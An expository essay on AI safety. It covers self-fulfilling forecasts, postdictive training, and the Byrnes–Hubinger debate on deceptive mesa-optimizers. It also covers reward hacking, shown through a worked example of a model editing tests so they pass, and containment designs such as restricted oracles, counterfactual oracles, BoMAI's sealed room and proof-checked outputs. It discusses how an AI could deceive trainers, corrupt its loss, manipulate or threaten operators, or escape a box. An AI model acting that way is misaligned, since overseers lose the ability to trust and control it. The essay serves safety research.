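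A common way to score a forecast is by its squared error. If the system forecasts an event with probability $p$ and the event happens, the error is $(1-p)^2$. If the event doesn't happen, the error is $p^2$. Let $q$ be the event's actual probability. The expected error is then

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and $q(1-q)$ measures how unpredictable the event is, with its maximum at $q = 1/2$. If the forecast can't affect the event, $q$ is fixed and the system can reduce its error only by moving $p$ closer to $q$. If it can, the system can also reduce its error by making the event more predictable.

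Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the probability that a city's pharmacies will run out of a medicine this week. Readers react to the forecast, and only three forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that the actual probability after publication equals the published one.

| Published forecast | What readers do | Actual probability of a shortage | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
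| 0.05 | Almost nobody buys extra. | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.50 | Some households buy extra. | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 0.95 | Most households buy extra. | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

All three forecasts are honest, and each has an expected error of $p(1-p)$. The two extremes have the same expected error, less than a fifth of the middle forecast's, although one leaves the pharmacies stocked and the other empties them. If the panic were slightly more reliable, so that the highest self-consistent forecast was 0.96, its error would be 0.0384. A system that chose the self-consistent forecast with the lowest error would then cause the shortage through its published forecast alone.

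The forecast with the lowest error need not even be honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. In their formula, the actual probability after a forecast of $p$ is

$$q(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9),$$

so the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The two outer ones each have an expected squared error of 0.09. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the actual probability becomes 0.946 and the expected error is only 0.054. An AI that minimized its error would therefore announce a certain run, which overstates what it believes and makes the run very likely.

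Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem arises with every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. Such a rule gives an honest forecast the best expected score, provided that the forecast can't affect the outcome. For each rule, there are cases where the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast that treats no outcome as certain or impossible is almost never self-consistent.

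They also generated random examples with five possible outcomes. In the 948 cases that their software finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences across the five outcomes. For events with only two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can make this distance as small as desired by choosing a scoring rule that penalizes the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. No scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

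These results concern a forecaster that knows how people will react and chooses its forecast to get the best score. Ordinary machine learning might not produce such a forecaster. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered the prize for a clear account of what could go wrong with a predictor that has no special awareness of itself. He gives the example of a stock analyst who thinks a share is overvalued but realizes that publishing this view would make investors sell. The analyst has to do an extra search to find a column that stays true after publication, and a predictor wouldn't do that search by default.

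Lukas Finnveden replied that this depends on when the data arrive. If developers train the system on a fixed collection of past situations and outcomes, its guesses can't affect the outcomes. But if they let it make forecasts in the real world, wait, and then adjust it according to what happened, training could select systems that find self-consistent forecasts. John_Maxwell said this sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training reinforces those that lead to reward. Finnveden worried that developers might end up doing reinforcement learning while believing they were only training a predictor.

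### Guesses about data that already exist

Byrnes recommends removing the incentive through postdictive learning, in which the system guesses data that were fixed before it made the guess. During GPT-3's training, for example, software hid the next word of a text, had the model guess it and then revealed it. Someone had probably written that word years earlier, so no guess could change it.

Learning from a prediction about the future is different. Suppose a passenger boards a train at 8:00 and predicts that it will arrive before 9:00, but it arrives at 9:15. If she reviews what she knew at 8:00 and corrects her reasoning at that time, she is learning from a prediction error. Byrnes thinks people seldom do this well, and that brains mostly learn from postdiction. For example, someone who opens a parcel expecting a book and finds a screwdriver is surprised by light that has already reached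 the eye.

In the formula for expected error, postdiction makes $q$ independent of $p$. The term $q(1-q)$ is then a constant, so the only way to reduce the error is to guess more accurately. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the essential condition is that the guess can't influence the answer, and that a prediction about the future can also meet it. A forecaster could seal each forecast in an envelope until the event is over.

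A system trained on postdiction can still become good at forecasting. Someone who drives to a shop to buy bread and sees a "CLOSED" sign has to correct the whole plan as well as their expectation about the door. Byrnes argues that a system learning from such surprises picks up patterns that extend over hours or days and is surprised less often over time.

People can restore the incentive by secretly acting on the guesses. In Byrnes's example, a postdictive learner receives share prices while its operators watch what it expects. If it keeps expecting a share to rise and the share doesn't, they conclude that the share is undervalued and buy it, which raises the price. They do nothing if it keeps expecting a share to fall, because they don't like betting on falling prices.

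Suppose prices would otherwise rise and fall equally often, but the purchases make the price rise 90 percent of the time when the learner expects a rise. Its "up" guesses are then correct 90 percent of the time and its "down" guesses only 50 percent, so training pushes it towards guessing "up". Byrnes expects it to eventually stop predicting falls. Each price is already fixed when the learner guesses it, but the learner's earlier guesses helped determine it.

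Vanessa Kosoy described an even simpler case in a comment under John_Maxwell's post. The outcome is either A or B. If the system predicts A, A happens 99 percent of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The system estimates how often each outcome occurs, assuming that its predictions have no effect, and predicts each one with that frequency. If it predicts B in half of the rounds, B happens in 50.5 percent of them, so its estimate for B goes up. The same thing happens at every frequency below 100 percent, so a difference of one percentage point is enough for the system to end up always predicting B.

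People who act on a machine's predictions can produce a similar drift. In the same comments, Demski gives the example of a person who asks the machine what they will do and tends to do whatever it predicts. Their behavior becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and it increasingly makes the predictions that work best as suggestions. The result is self-fulfilling forecasts, although neither the person nor the machine is searching for them. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* adds a version in which puzzled operators keep asking the same question. Each forecast takes the previous one into account, until the answers settle on one that is consistent with the effects of publishing it.

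The lack of an incentive therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend training methods that hold the outcome's probability fixed while improving the forecast, then update that probability and repeat. In the bank example, an initial forecast of 0.5 leads to an actual probability of 0.476, which becomes the next forecast, and the forecasts keep falling to 0.1. An initial forecast of 0.7 leads to 0.718, and the forecasts keep rising to 0.9. The method reaches an honest forecast without using the score to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, but depositors are much worse off if the initial forecast is above 0.6.

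Byrnes suggests three ways to avoid the share-price problem:

- The operators can leave the learner alone until training has ended for good, and only then study its model of the world.
- They can look at its guesses but keep any resulting decisions from affecting its later data.
- They can tell it what they have seen and done, so that it learns "the price rose because people read my guess and bought the share" instead of "the price rose as I expected".

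He didn't consider the last option foolproof, because the learner could misunderstand what it was told, especially early in training. He thought the share-price loop was probably dangerous, but every catastrophe he could think of from it sounded far-fetched.

### The loss on paper and the loss in the machine

Even if all the data are fixed, a system could get a better score by corrupting the computer that calculates it. This is conceivable because of a hardware flaw called Rowhammer, in which repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in a neighboring row. If a model's own calculations happened to flip the right bits, they could change the stored loss, the number that measures the model's mistakes and that training tries to lower.

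The training method determines whether such an accident would develop into a strategy. Backpropagation uses the program's formulas to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The software then moves every weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. Trial and error changes the weights, runs the model again and keeps the changes that lower the measured loss. Numerical differentiation changes one weight at a time and measures the effect on the loss, so a model with a million weights needs 1,000,001 runs.

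Byrnes writes $f(\theta)$ for the loss that the formulas give for weights $\theta$, and $F(\theta)$ for the loss that the physical machine produces. The two are normally equal, but they differ if running the model with certain weights corrupts the hardware, for example by flipping a bit. Backpropagation follows the slope of $f$, because the formulas contain no term for a flipped bit. Trial and error and numerical differentiation follow $F$.

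Suppose a made-up model has a single weight $\theta$, and $f(\theta) = (\theta - 3)^2 + 5$. When $\theta$ is above 5, running the model corrupts the memory and lowers the stored loss by $10(\theta - 5)$.

| Weight $\theta$ | Loss by the formula, $f$ | Loss in the machine, $F$ | Slope of $f$ | Slope of $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 14 | 4 | +6 | −4 |
| 8 | 30 | 0 | +10 | 0 |

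If the weight is at 6, backpropagation moves it down towards 3, where the model's guesses are best. Trial and error moves it up towards 8, where the guesses are much worse but the corrupted loss is 0. For real networks, Byrnes claims only that backpropagation would be as likely to lose a hardware exploit as to keep it, because nothing in $f$ rewards improving the exploit.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts that affect events. If $q$ depends on $p$, the slope of the expected squared error is

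$$2(p-q) + q'(p)\,(1-2p),$$

where $q'(p)$ is the rate at which the actual probability changes with the forecast. Backpropagation on recorded outcomes follows only $2(p-q)$, because it treats the outcomes as given. Trial and error in the real world follows the whole expression, including the part that comes from influence. In the bank example at the honest forecast of 0.9, $2(p-q)$ is zero but the rest is about −0.51. Backpropagation would leave the forecast where it is, while trial and error would raise it.

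Hardware faults can also corrupt the slope calculation. Byrnes accepts this, but he doesn't expect training to search for faults that corrupt it more reliably. A bigger gap is that developers often train several models and keep the one with the lowest measured loss. That choice adds a little trial and error, which follows $F$ even if backpropagation trained every model. Backpropagation also doesn't protect against a system that already has a goal and deliberately looks for a hardware flaw.

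### Deception through the intended output channel

Hubinger raised the possibility of such a goal in the comments on Byrnes's post, during a dispute about mesa-optimizers. These are trained systems that are themselves optimizers. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described an optimizer as a system that searches through possible plans or actions according to some objective. Training a system to find good answers can produce such a search inside it, with an objective that differs from the one used in training.

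Byrnes thought postdictive training would probably produce mesa-optimizers and that they would be harmless. A learner might, for example, compare several ways of processing a sentence and use the one that seemed most promising. If its standard for "promising" was slightly wrong, the learner would make worse guesses until training corrected the standard. He called this a capability problem, not a safety problem.

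Hubinger replied that a deceptively aligned system could have almost any internal goal. Such a system pursues the training objective only as a means to a different goal. It might guess words accurately because accurate guesses keep training from changing it, then act differently once people rely on it. The system needs only its intended output channel for this, because it gives the answers that training rewards.

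Byrnes replied that he had a "low-confidence hunch" that, under suitable conditions, training would produce a model that does exclusively within-universe processing. He was much more confident that such a model wouldn't be frightening. He reasoned that none of the low-level instructions it runs would happen because of an anticipated effect on the outside world, so it wouldn't steal computing power or resist being switched off, except by a freak accident.

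Hubinger and Byrnes partly meant different things by breaking the fourth wall. Hubinger was describing the route by which deception affects training when he said that it "need not be 4th-wall-breaking", since that effect passes through the intended output channel. By Byrnes's definition, a system that gives good answers now so that it can pursue a goal in the world later does break the fourth wall, because it chooses its processing steps for their anticipated effects. This makes the second step of Byrnes's argument nearly true by definition, at least about what the system tries to do, though a sincere answer can still do harm that nobody foresaw. Most of the real disagreement is therefore about whether training would produce only within-universe processing.

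Byrnes argued that training doesn't incentivize a postdictive learner to start 4th-wall-breaking processing. By "incentivized" he meant that doing a little of something improves the training score and doing more improves it further. In his view, a learner that does no such processing would gain nothing from doing a little, so training would have no gradual way to build it.

Hubinger expected deception mainly because a deceptive system might be simple and training tends to find simple solutions, rather than because training would reward deception step by step. Explaining a system as the simplest way to get a good score doesn't involve any effect on the outside world, but the system could still have terrible effects there.

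Byrnes replied that two explanations can be true at once. Suppose weight number 9,876 has the value 1.2345. One explanation is that the best-scoring model has that value there. Another might be that the value is part of a strategy for exploiting the Rowhammer flaw in the chips, and would be different without that flaw. Hubinger accepted this, but noted that it weakened the argument from incentives. If simplicity can also explain why 4th-wall-breaking processing appears, then the lack of a direct reward for it doesn't show that it won't appear.

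Byrnes found the simplicity argument very plausible for a robot that makes widgets. The robot has to choose substitute materials, negotiate with suppliers and repair itself, so any successful model must be able to plan in the real world. The simplest such model might combine that ability with a very simple goal, such as making its camera image completely white. It would still make widgets during training, because doing so would help it reach that goal later.

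A postdictive learner only has to guess data. Byrnes thought that a model with no ability to plan in the real world would do this equally well and would be simpler. He then raised a possible objection that planning might not be a separate part that adds complexity, because a system that can already predict events and search through strategies may have everything it needs to plan. Hubinger agreed that this was basically his objection. Byrnes said he would probably disagree with it, but he wasn't very certain.

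They still disagree about whether planning in the world takes much more complexity than predicting it. If it takes little more, training might not favor a harmless predictor over a deceptive one. If planning adds a lot of complexity, a bias toward simple models supports Byrnes's position. Neither offered a measurement. In principle, researchers could look inside trained predictors for calculations that compare the effects of the model's own outputs, but not finding any would be weak evidence that they are absent unless the search was very thorough.

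Hubinger had made a related argument in a 2019 comment on John_Maxwell's post. If the training data contain enough information about a predictor for it to form a model of itself, it will represent its decision process both in the part that makes predictions and in its model of the world. A simpler network would use the same machinery for both, and so would identify itself with the predictor in its world model. John_Maxwell replied that training data are rarely about the model being trained, and that people have to learn about their own brains by observation despite having one. He thought that sharing machinery between two calculations did not amount to recognizing oneself.

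Byrnes also thinks self-knowledge is compatible with within-universe processing. He imagines giving a learner its own earlier internal activity as additional data to predict. The learner could treat this as one more set of numbers and never try to influence what it will see next. Another commenter objected that a system trained on enough text would have to understand security exploits, and even articles about AI alignment, to predict that text. Byrnes agreed, but thought a system could predict that security researchers will find exploits without treating its own calculations as events in the physical world. This separation would resemble the Cartesian boundary but exist only in the system's reasoning.

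Byrnes does not claim that the separation is unbreakable. Some people take seriously the idea that our universe is a computer simulation, and a few may try to influence whoever is running it. If they are right, someone outside the simulation would see ordinary processing within it start trying to affect the outside world, with no outside prompting. Byrnes thinks this would be a bigger step for a postdictive learner than for people, because people already choose actions for their consequences and the learner does not.

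A predictor could also do damage by imitating a person in so much detail that it might carry out the steps that person would take to break out of the simulation. Kosoy described a similar danger, in which some of the hypotheses a predictor considers could themselves be intelligent agents. They would predict correctly until the predictor relied on them, then issue one forecast designed to cause irreversible harm. Byrnes was mildly optimistic that an AGI could learn not to run detailed simulations of possible adversaries, but that depends on the rest of the AGI already having safe aims.

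### When influence is the task

Reinforcement learning removes much of the protection offered by postdiction, in which a model guesses something that is already fixed. In reinforcement learning on tool use, a model runs programs, searches the web or sends messages, and is then rewarded according to the result, which its outputs are supposed to change.

Developers often use backpropagation for this kind of training too, but it no longer has the same effect. In a basic version of the method, training changes the weights in the direction

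$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \, \nabla \log \pi(a)\right],$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$, $R$ is the reward that follows and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many attempts. Backpropagation calculates $\nabla \log \pi(a)$, the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. But $R$ is a number that someone or something measures after the action. If the model raised it by corrupting the measurement, the formula makes that action more likely as well. In Byrnes's terms, training now follows $F$.

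Reward hacking is getting reward in a way the developers did not intend. Suppose developers train a model to repair software and give it a reward of 1 if the repaired program passes a set of tests. The model can try to repair the fault, which works 60 percent of the time, or it can edit the tests so that they always pass. At first it edits the tests in 10 of every 1,000 attempts. Of the other 990, 594 succeed, so the average reward is 0.604.

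Many training methods compare each reward with this average. An attempt that edits the tests scores 0.396 above it, while an attempt at an honest repair scores 0.004 below it on average. Training therefore makes editing the tests more common for as long as it goes unpunished. The model needs no side channel, because editing a file is one of its permitted tool calls. Reward hacking is easier to explain than deceptive alignment because the model only has to try the shortcut occasionally and needs no hidden long-term goal.

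Byrnes's distinction is less reassuring here than it might seem. If the files and tests are on an isolated computer, they are arguably part of the intended algorithm, like the room around a simulated robot, and the model's processing counts as within-universe. When developers later connect the model to real websites and people, it keeps its habit of choosing actions for their results. Even if its weights haven't changed, the same processing then breaks the fourth wall.

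Longer tasks make the model more like the robot that makes widgets. To complete a project that takes weeks, a system has to predict how people and machines will respond, and revise its plans when its predictions are wrong. Byrnes's reply to Hubinger relied on the claim that a postdictive learner does not need such planning, so it does not cover a system whose training directly rewards planning.

In 2019 Byrnes hoped that pure predictive learning might be enough to build a safe AGI. By 2021 he thought AGI would probably need reinforcement learning as well, and he limited his argument to the predictive component of a larger system. He expected the whole system to be dangerously misaligned by default, and called proof that the predictive component was safe an "infinitesimal step" towards making the whole system safe.

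Hubinger later became more positive about pure predictors. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call training them the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, because prediction is such a simple objective. Inner alignment means getting a trained system to pursue the objective used in its training. In his exchange with Byrnes, Hubinger had used simplicity as a reason to expect deception. The two positions are compatible, because the outcome depends on whether an honest predictor or a deceptive planner is the simpler way to get the same score.

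Hubinger and colleagues argue that training a model on prediction isn't enough to make it safe. In their view, a model known only to have been trained on a prediction task can't safely be used for anything, because it could behave in any way at all in new situations. Even a genuine predictor could be dangerous if it predicted the output of a malign AI without its users realizing. Their main remedy is to choose the model's inputs carefully so that it predicts the output of trustworthy people instead.

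In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger recalls his personal estimates, from the start of 2024, of the probability that training would cause catastrophic misalignment in each of three ways. He gave the highest, 20 to 25 percent, to large amounts of reinforcement learning that rewards results on long tasks involving influence over the world. He gave 10 to 15 percent to reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a misaligned "persona", one of the characters a model can play, and 5 to 10 percent to simply making models trained on prediction larger.

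## Designs that restrict or change the output channel

Developers who can't be sure what a system has learned to value can still control what it may output, who receives the output and when rewards arrive. Researchers have proposed several designs that do this. Each removes a particular incentive or ability but still requires people to trust something.

### A short list of permitted answers

A low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answer from a list that its operators have approved in advance. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) analyzes this design under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The paper assumes that the box works perfectly, but that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gets its highest possible reward by escaping. If the oracle could display any text it chose, at least one text would eventually lead to its release.

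The list blocks that plan because the dangerous text isn't on it, though the oracle would still gain from escaping. Operators can write the list by hand, or estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and permit only shorter ones. Either way, someone has to judge correctly which messages are harmless.

An oracle that picks one of the chemists' 1,024 compounds gives $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of information. A hundred such answers carry 1,000 bits, enough for a 100-word message from a vocabulary of 1,024 words. An oracle that maximized its total reward over all hundred questions could give answers that were individually harmless but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require episodic reward, under which the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer.

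Using a separate oracle for each part of a question can bring the problem back. For example, suppose the operators trust no message longer than 5 bits but want a 10-bit answer, so they ask one oracle for each half. If they can check and reward the first half before they start the second oracle, neither oracle gains by working with the other. If they can judge only the complete answer, each could gain by supplying half of a message that gets them both released.

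Limiting the number of bits in an answer doesn't limit the importance of the decision it settles. The number of bits, $\log_2 n$, depends only on the number $n$ of possible answers, not on how much their outcomes differ. Suppose a hospital must give 10,000 patients either drug A, which would save 9,000 of them, or drug B, which would save 1,000. An answer of "A" or "B" carries one bit and decides whether 8,000 more patients live. A name for a new ward, chosen from 1,024 suggestions, carries ten bits but has almost no effect on anyone's health.

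The list also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions, because people read the answer before anyone scores it. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine an oracle that names the company whose shares will do best over the next week. The oracle earns a reward of 1 if that company comes first and 0 if it comes last, with evenly spaced rewards in between. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, it could earn the full reward by naming a company that their purchases would push to the top.

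The safest questions are those where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. For some other questions, the operators can base the reward on a comparison. To find out which research project deserves money, they could fund the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. This makes success easier to judge, but the operators must fund two projects for each answer, and a single comparison could easily be wrong by chance.

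### An answer scored only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for influencing readers. Take the forecast of a medicine shortage in a city's pharmacies this week, which has a probability of 0.05 if nobody reads the forecast. An episode goes as follows:

1. The oracle writes a number to sealed storage.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. Here it does so with probability 0.01.
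3. In an erasure, no person ever sees the number. An automatic system waits until the end of the week, checks whether the pharmacies ran out, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then do the operators read the number.

The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ is what actually happens, $o$ is the oracle's answer and $S$ is a proper scoring rule.

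In an erasure, a forecast of 0.95 has an expected squared error of 0.8575, about 18 times that of an honest forecast of 0.05. The higher forecast could cause a panic only in episodes where the oracle gets no reward. The small chance of an erasure reduces the expected reward of every answer by the same factor, so it doesn't change which answer is best. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world does not affect the oracle's reward.

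The argument fails if erased answers reach people. Suppose a technician who maintains the scoring system sometimes reads them. The oracle's reward then depends partly on what the technician does, so the oracle has a reason to influence the technician.

The strength of that reason depends on the format of the answer. If the answer is a single number, choosing it to influence the technician usually makes it less accurate, which lowers the oracle's reward whenever the erasure works. If the answer also includes an explanation that the scorer ignores, the oracle can combine an accurate number with a persuasive message without losing any reward, so even a tiny chance of a leak would make the message worth including.

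The scoring system also has to resist manipulation, since it receives the answer in every erasure. An answer that exploited a bug in the scoring software could get a high reward without being accurate. The random device must also be outside the oracle's control, because the oracle is rewarded only in erasures.

Armstrong and O'Rourke add a rule about repeated questions. After an erasure, frustrated operators might ask a second oracle the same question and act on its answer. If the first oracle predicted this, it would forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, which is not the forecast the operators wanted.

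A test of the idea used a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, a company earned a fixed baseline profit. When the forecast was public, it earned 70 percent of the baseline plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company with a baseline of 6 and a public forecast of 6 therefore earned 7.8.

The network learned only from the erased episodes, and its error there fell to zero. Its error in the public episodes stayed above zero because real profits were 30 percent higher than even a perfect counterfactual forecast. A system that learned from public episodes could have settled on a forecast of 10.5 for the same company, because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. The experiment shows the difference between the two kinds of forecast, but the network was too small to try to manipulate anyone.

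A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can still be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because someone acts on them. For example, a warning that a bridge will collapse next year is most valuable if it leads engineers to repair the bridge.

However, if the chance of an erasure is 1 in 100, the oracle needs about 100 questions for each one it learns from. Each question also needs an outcome that an automatic system can measure. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, the operators must be prepared to test it without having seen the answer if an erasure occurs.

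Later work on the design has been theoretical. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the imagined world the system uses to choose its answer. The accuracy of that world then matters much more, because no real erasure enforces the separation.

### A sealed room whose door ends the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer that runs it. At each step, the computer displays a text of limited length, and the operator reads it and types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

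The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps give zero reward. A time limit ends the episode if the operator stays too long. A new episode can start only after an operator has come back and the door has locked again.

BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode. Even if it could display a message that would persuade the operator to give it control of a bank, it would gain nothing, because all the rewards for that episode would be final by the time the operator reached the bank. More intelligence wouldn't change this. Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as an exception to instrumental convergence because any power it sought would be limited to the inside of the room.

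The BoMAI design calls for a room that no information can leave during an episode, but the argument about incentives doesn't require perfect isolation. If the hum of the fan reaches the corridor, BoMAI benefits only if someone there can then influence the room and change BoMAI's reward before the episode ends. This makes the design less sensitive to outward leaks, which davidad thinks developers can never fully prevent.

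A more difficult problem is that BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it could learn something false or inconvenient. It might form the hypothesis that its reward is the number in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. In that case, the operator could leave the room and start a process that later changed the memory, so the rewards wouldn't be final when the door opens, and BoMAI would have a reason to influence the outside world. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything BoMAI has observed.

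Cohen and colleagues address this problem by favoring hypotheses that need little memory during an episode. A hypothesis that uses $\ell$ cells of memory gets a starting weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A hypothesis in which the outside world affects current rewards must track that world during the episode, so it should need extra memory. If it needs 20 extra cells, its weight falls by a factor of about a million when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by a factor of $10^{20}$ when $\beta$ is 0.1.

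Their safety theorem concerns "benign" world models, meaning roughly those in which an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events caused by actions in that episode. It can be written as

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left(\exists i_0 \; \forall i > i_0 : \hat{\nu}^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right) = 1,$$

where $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$ is the world model that BoMAI considers most probable at the start of episode $i$. In words, with a severe enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will almost certainly reach an episode after which it always plans with a benign model. The result rests on three assumptions:

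- The true environment is among the hypotheses BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

An agent whose hypotheses include the true environment would need so many of them that nobody could run it. The assumption about memory is plausible but has little direct support. Cohen and colleagues found that, among programs with above-median results on OpenAI Gym, a public collection of tasks for learning agents, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This shows a general tendency, but the theorem requires a rule with no exceptions among accurate models.

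The theorem also doesn't give a time by which BoMAI becomes safe. Informally, Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from this. "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" also proves that the probability of using the mentor falls towards zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

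BoMAI's answers affect the world outside the room only through what the operator remembers and does afterwards. BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, and these may contain errors the operator can't detect. A two-year drug trial can't finish before the door opens, so its result can't count towards the reward. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a later episode to ask for the strongest objections to a proposal, and they regard a deceived operator as a fixable problem rather than a dangerous one. But if the operator acts on a wrong answer about a drug before anyone finds the mistake, patients could suffer even though BoMAI had no incentive to affect anything outside the room.

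BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues doubt this would work, because BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could choose to do nothing after leaving.

The design remains theoretical. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) continued this line of work. Michael Cohen, the BoMAI paper's lead author, has since contributed to Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that only makes predictions.

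### Outputs that come with a proof

BoMAI's operator is a weak point because a wrong answer can still be convincing. As Christiano suggested for his encrypted box, people could instead accept an answer only if it comes with a mathematical proof that can be checked by a small, trusted program, which flattery and fear can't influence.

davidad made this idea the basis of Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. People first write a world model, which describes how the relevant part of the world behaves, and a specification, which states what must or must not happen. An AI then produces a program or design, together with evidence that it meets the specification within that model. If the checker accepts the evidence, people can use the program.

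Suppose an AI designs a temperature controller for a medicine warehouse. Let $x_t$ be the difference between the actual and the target temperature after $t$ hours. According to the world model, the controller removes a fifth of the difference each hour, and weather and open doors add or subtract at most one degree:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + d_t, \qquad |d_t| \le 1.$$

The specification requires the difference never to exceed 5 degrees. If it is at most 5 now, it will be at most $0.8 \times 5 + 1 = 5$ an hour later. The same reasoning applies to every later hour, so a warehouse that starts within the limit stays within it. Checking this proof takes one line, however hard it was to find the controller.

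The medicine could still spoil. During a power cut, the controller can't correct the temperature, which can drift from the target by a degree an hour and be more than 5 degrees off in the sixth hour, even if it started exactly on target. In that case the world model was wrong. If the medicine breaks down at 4 degrees above the target, the specification was wrong. The checker would accept the proof in both cases, because the proof is correct.

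Ammann accepts in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore developing ways to help people examine both, for instance by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also plans monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model while a system runs. In the warehouse, such a monitor could detect that the temperature is rising faster than the equation allows.

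Proofs reduce the opportunities for reward hacking. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad says feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case. An AI could still exploit a flaw in the checker or a loophole in the specification.

The programme has changed direction since it began in 2024. One of its original aims was to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks safety proofs. Ammann, who is now the programme's director, thinks timely international agreement is less likely than before. In November 2025 ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialized AI for the programme, because davidad expected general frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved £18 million from that work into its mathematical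 tools.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in total and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. davidad is now a technical advisor. The programme ends in 2027. Its near-term aim is to make important software and hardware more secure, which is narrower than controlling the output of every powerful AI.

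Formal proofs have already secured some real systems. A US defence research programme showed that formally verified software, including the operating system kernel seL4, could withstand sustained attacks on a crewed helicopter. But the effort needed to write such proofs has historically grown steeply with the size of the system. Ammann hopes AI can change this.

### What a proof settles in mathematics

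Mathematical proofs don't depend on a model of the physical world, so they can establish more than proofs in engineering can. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Some of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

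Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a formal version. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of 372 results. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. It isn't clear whether any of the seventeen had formal versions.

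Mathematicians can accept a formally proved theorem without trusting the model or following the proof, provided they trust Lean and have read the statement that Lean checked. If a proof hasn't been formalized, someone has to follow the argument, and an expert can miss a subtle mistake in a well-written proof. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the unformalized proofs may contain errors.

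Reading the formal statement is essential because it serves as the specification. Suppose a manuscript claims to prove the twin prime conjecture, the unproven statement that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. The formal version requires only that the primes in each pair differ by at most 2, and its writer forgot to require that they be different. Any prime can then be paired with itself, so the formal statement follows from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, but the manuscript would not have proved the conjecture.

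A correct formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science points out. It doesn't show that the result is safe to publish either. A fast method for factoring large numbers could be proved correct and still let criminals break widely used encryption. A proof can replace trust in the model about whether a precise statement is true, but people still have to judge what will happen if they publish or use the result.

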